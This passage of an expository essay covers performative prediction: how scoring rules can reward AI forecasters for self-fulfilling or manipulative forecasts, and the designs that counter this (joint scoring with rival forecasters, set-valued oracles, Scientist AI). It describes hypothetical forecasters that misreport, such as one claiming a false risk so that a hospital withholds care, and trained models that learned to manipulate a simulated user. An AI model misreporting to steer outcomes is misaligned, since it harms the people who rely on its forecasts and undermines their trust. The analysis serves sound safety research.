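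Scientist AI still changes the kind of error. Bengio and colleagues require the hypothesis class to contain a correct model of the world, including the effects of the Predictor's answers. The right observations would then correct any wrong belief that fits all the data, as they would correct the diner's belief about dishes never ordered. If the agency announced nothing in 20 regions for a year and two of them had shortages, that result would be about 1,570 times as probable under the hypothesis that announcements have an effect as under the hypothesis that they have none. The odds of 1,024 to 1 against the effect would become about 1.5 to 1 in its favour, and a second year with the same result would raise them to about 2,400 to 1. An agency whose hypothesis class contained only constant shortage rates would just lower its estimate a little after seeing the same 20 regions.

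A real dataset would also contain evidence that this archive lacks, such as crop records showing that harvests rarely fail and other episodes of panic buying showing how households respond to warnings. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future, so the Predictor could apply what it learned from those episodes to its own announcements. They also require that the data eventually reveal everything about the world's causal structure that observations can reveal. Whoever collects the data must meet this requirement. When two theories fit equally well, the Predictor averages them. It will not run the missing experiment itself because, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain, it has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world.

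That average can still lead to the missing experiment. If the Predictor thought the two hypotheses equally likely, it would estimate the risk of shortage at 50 per cent with the announcement and 30 per cent without it, a difference in log-odds of about 0.85. A Guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the forecast, and data from the regions without an announcement would soon show the effect. If the Predictor instead put the odds at 1,024 to 1 against the effect, the difference would be less than 0.002. The Guardrail would then release the forecast every year, and people would have to get the evidence by withholding some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does from the start.

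## Limiting the choice among self-fulfilling answers

A forecaster that represents its own influence can work out what would follow each forecast it might announce. Which forecast it chooses depends on what its designers reward.

### Why a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty

Suppose a forecaster announces x and the event then has probability q. Its expected squared error is

(x − q)² + q(1 − q)

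The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast has no effect on q, only the first term depends on x, so the honest report x = q is best. Once q = f(x), the forecast changes both terms, and a forecaster may benefit from a small misreport that makes the event more predictable.

In a region where harvests alone would cause a shortage one year in five and people react weakly to warnings, the probability of a shortage might be f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2x when the forecast is x. The only self-fulfilling forecast is then 25 per cent. The expected squared error is 0.6x² − 0.2x + 0.2, which is lowest at x = 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

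| Forecast | Resulting risk | Cost of misreporting | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2000 |

The best-scoring forecaster therefore announces 16.7 per cent while believing that the risk is 23.3 per cent. Such misreporting is hard to avoid, because a small step e away from a fixed point adds a misreporting penalty proportional to e² but changes the unpredictability of the outcome in proportion to e. A small enough step in the right direction therefore improves the expected score. The exception is a fixed point of 50 per cent, where unpredictability is at its peak and a small step barely changes it.

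Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed in a particular model that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues, later proved more generally that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that fixed point and no other, yet gives a different forecast a better score. The proof uses a public that follows the forecast almost completely. If people followed it completely, every forecast would come true and the forecaster would pick a highly predictable outcome. Weakening the reaction slightly leaves only one true forecast but hardly changes the scores. Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad enough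 distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

They also limited the size of the error. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, if the slope of f never exceeds s in either direction, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|x − f(x)| ≤ s · |x − ½|

In the example both sides equal 0.067. The error can thus never exceed half the slope, or 10 percentage points when s is 0.2. In simulations with linear reactions, the largest errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at higher slopes because outcomes follow the forecast more closely and no forecast can go beyond 0 or 1. With five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point.

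### Rewarding forecasts that come true

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can shrink the error. One such rule gives an honest forecast of x an expected score of e^(kx). If the reaction function has a constant slope s, the best-scoring forecast exceeds the true probability by s/k, unless it reaches the edge of the range. With k = 80, a food agency that knew how its forecasts affected shortages would announce 55 per cent, and shortages would occur 54 per cent of the time. Under squared error, it would have announced 0 or 100 per cent.

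However, this rule penalizes a small error about 600,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, so a system trained with it might barely learn to forecast near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule this accurate has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength. The unavoidable error in their proof is modest, though, at about 0.013 times the reaction's strength for weak reactions.

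These results concern rules that compare one forecast with one outcome. If the same forecast precedes many outcomes, the user can estimate the unpredictability and subtract it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a penalty for yes-or-no events,

(m − x)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

where m is the share of n independent cases in which the event occurs. Suppose the food agency forecasts for 100 independent regions. If it announces zero and ten regions have shortages, the penalty is 0.0091. If it announces 50 per cent and 50 regions have shortages, the penalty is −0.0025. The average penalty is (x − f(x))², so making shortages more predictable no longer helps. But the method needs several outcomes per forecast.

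Training that holds outcomes fixed, like the gradient descent that led the food agency to 50 per cent, also removes the reward for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues explain this with a game in which one player chooses a forecast x to match a probability q, and the other chooses q to match f(x). If both choose at once, the only equilibria are forecasts that come true. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the reply, it picks the best-scoring forecast instead.

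Retraining and gradient descent resemble the simultaneous game. Learning that minimises regret also leads to fixed points, if regret means how much better another forecast would have scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's own announcements produced. A prediction market ends up close to a fixed point when every trader has little weight.

Policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, restore the first mover's advantage, as trial and error did for the food agency. Choosing training settings by total score can also restore it, even if each training run holds outcomes fixed.

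### What a forecast that comes true guarantees

One of the examples in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* recalls Merton's solvent bank. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability x of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(x) = x − 1.5 · (x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true. Because each is a fixed point, a reader who sees one can rely on it when deciding what to do with their savings. But the reader cannot tell from it that another forecast would have led to a different result. After a forecast of 90 per cent the bank will probably fail, although a forecast of zero would have left the risk at 8 per cent.

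Accuracy does not favour the bank's survival either. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts. A forecaster that minimised this error over all possible forecasts would announce that a run was certain. The run would then happen 94.6 per cent of the time, giving an expected error of 0.054. The lowest expected error for any forecast below one half is about 0.078.

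When several forecasts of a yes-or-no event would be self-fulfilling, every strictly proper rule gives its best score to the highest or the lowest of them. The rule based on e^(kx) favours the highest, and its mirror image favours the lowest. Designers could choose between these rules to steer the system towards the 10 per cent forecast, but they would have to know in advance whether the highest or the lowest forecast was the good one.

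### Two forecasters in competition

A user who controls the response to a forecast can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates why this is attractive but not enough, using an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No single forecast can match the actual risk, because any forecast above 70 per cent leads to a risk of 20 per cent, and any other leads to a risk of 90 per cent. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent has the lowest expected squared error, 0.13, but it denies these patients the extra care.

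Suppose the hospital instead asks for the risk with care and the risk without it, and chooses the option with the lower risk. An honest forecaster answers 20 and 90 per cent, so the hospital provides care and the expected squared error is 0.16. A forecaster can reduce the expected error to 0.09 by falsely claiming that the risk with care is 95 per cent. The hospital then withholds care, so the false claim is never tested and the forecast of 90 per cent proves correct. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster and a user who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this kind of misreporting.

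Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and to penalise each by its own error minus its rival's. If their forecasts for the chosen action are x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is q, the first forecaster's expected penalty under squared error is

(x₁ − q)² − (x₂ − q)²

The unpredictability q(1 − q) is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable action no longer helps either of them.

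The hospital must also judge each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts and take the action that looks best. Hudson's theorem states that in every equilibrium the user takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and both forecasters are honest about that action.

The proof starts from the fact that each forecaster can guarantee a penalty of zero by copying the other, so in equilibrium neither can do better or worse than zero. It then shows that any harmful lie would give the rival a way to do better:

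- Suppose both forecasters claim that the risk with care is 95 per cent. If one switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the hospital believes it and provides care. The honest forecaster's expected error is then 0.5625 lower than its rival's.
- Suppose one forecaster claims that only 10 per cent die without care, so the hospital withholds it. The other can report the true figure of 90 per cent without changing the decision, because the hospital considers only the more favourable forecast. Its expected error is 0.64 lower.

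Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the guarantee.

The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If they make the same mistake, their penalties cancel, which matters because language models' errors are often correlated. The forecasters must also choose their reports separately. Two copies of a program that always gave the same answer would score zero whatever they reported. The user must be willing to ignore the less favourable forecast when the two disagree, although averaging also works if there are two forecasters and the user maximises expected utility.

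Forecasts can again influence outcomes if the list of actions is too coarse. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish, so a pessimistic forecast might lead them to order a cheaper meal. A finer list can be very long, but the user can repeatedly split it in half, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. If a forecaster first predicts which action the user will take, a single comparison between that action and all the others is enough.

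Forecasts about actions the user doesn't take are less reliable, because forecasters have no incentive to be honest about them. The user can improve these forecasts by choosing at random among several acceptable actions. An older method for a single forecaster required some chance of taking every action, even disastrous ones, which the user can exclude when there are two forecasters.

Hudson tested the method on an artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user favoured actions with high expected utility. The training deliberately allowed models to gain from influencing the user. A model trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility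 stopped improving. When models were trained in competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's utility kept improving.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from one model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition between identical predictions had an effect that was not significantly different from that of removing the reward. The user in these tests was a formula that reacted only to the predictions, so the tests do not show how well the method would work with people.

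### Answering with a range

Joint scoring works when the forecast affects events only through the user's action. This condition fails for the founder who asks about her startup, because investors react to the answer itself. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. Heitzig accepts this influence but tries to remove the oracle's choice among the three, since a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose. Heitzig's oracle announces a set of probabilities.

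Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C. But the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it and have no member in common, so there is no smallest set to single out. The whole range from 0 to 1 meets it too, and is useless. Heitzig therefore requires "strong self-consistency":

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any narrower answer that readers might take from C, including no answer. C must contain exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on some C′.

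A smallest set of this kind always exists, and in simple cases the oracle can build it step by step. In Heitzig's version of the example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle stays silent, so 0.4 must be in the set. If readers act on 0.4, the chance becomes 0.31. If they then act on 0.31 alone, it becomes 0.23, and if they act on both numbers, it becomes 0.27. Adding a value never removes an earlier one, so the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that the process has a smallest fixed point. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains a single number.

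For the startup, the smallest set contains all values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts at 0.4 and moves down. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value produces the range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is neutral among those values but gives the founder very little information.

The calculation is much simpler if the oracle may announce only intervals and two conditions hold. First, the reaction to a single number must be continuous and never decrease as the number rises. Second, announcing an interval must never lead to a result outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The answer is then the interval between the probability if the oracle stays silent and the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from that probability. Heitzig's startup example breaks the second condition,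 because vague answers move the outcome back towards 0.4, and its smallest set therefore has gaps.

The food agency can meet both conditions. Its reaction function, 0.1 + 0.8x, is continuous and increasing. If households respond to the midpoint of a range as they would to a single number, the result always lies between the reactions to the two ends, as the second condition requires. The risk is 10 per cent if the agency says nothing, and repeated retraining from there leads to 50 per cent, so the agency should announce a range of 10 to 50 per cent. Households then respond to the midpoint of 30 per cent, and shortages occur 34 per cent of the time, which is inside the range. If the vagueness of the forecast alarmed households so much that the risk rose to 55 per cent, the second condition would fail and the forecast would be wrong.

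The range is 40 percentage points wide, so a household deciding whether to stock up learns little from it. A government that knows the rule learns more, because one end is the risk without a forecast and the other is the risk if everyone keeps adjusting to the latest figure. Someone has to explain which end is which, because the value without a forecast can be the upper end, as it is for the startup. The rule stops the oracle from choosing its answer, but the announcement still raises the risk of shortage from 10 to 34 per cent.

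Near an unstable fixed point, the answer depends heavily on the estimate of what happens under silence. In the simplified startup example from the earlier section, the slope is 2 around 0.8. When investors respond to midpoints, a 0.79 chance of success under silence gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.79, while a 0.81 chance gives an interval from 0.81 to 0.90.

### What each design requires the forecaster to represent

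Heitzig's oracle must estimate what would happen after each set it could announce, and what would happen if it announced nothing. It can learn only from the outcome of the answer it gives, and Heitzig leaves open how it should estimate the other outcomes. The interval rule requires fewer estimates, but someone must still know that its second condition holds.

| Design | What the forecaster must represent | What settles the choice |
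|---|---|---|
| One forecast, with a scoring rule that keeps it nearly honest | The outcome after each forecast it could announce | The scoring rule |
| One forecast, trained with outcomes held fixed | Nothing about its own influence | The starting point and the training method |
| Joint scoring | The outcome of each action the user could take | The user's preferences |
| Set-valued answers | The outcome after each set it could announce, and after silence | A rule fixed in advance |

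A set-valued oracle with causation neglect would give a falsely precise answer. It would estimate the same risk whatever it announced, so its smallest consistent set would be a single number. A food agency that had learned only from its own records would answer exactly 50 per cent, and readers who knew the rule would infer from the lack of a range that the forecast had no influence.

Joint scoring can expose causation neglect if the user treats publication as one of the actions. Suppose two agencies report privately to a government, and both forecast a 50 per cent risk of a shortage whether or not the government publishes a warning. If one agency discovers that silence would cut the risk to 10 per cent, it gains by reporting this, because the government then stays silent and the agency's expected squared error is 0.16 lower than its rival's. This works only if at least one agency can consider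 that warnings cause shortages and has some evidence of it. If both have causation neglect, they agree on 50 per cent and the government has no reason to prefer silence.
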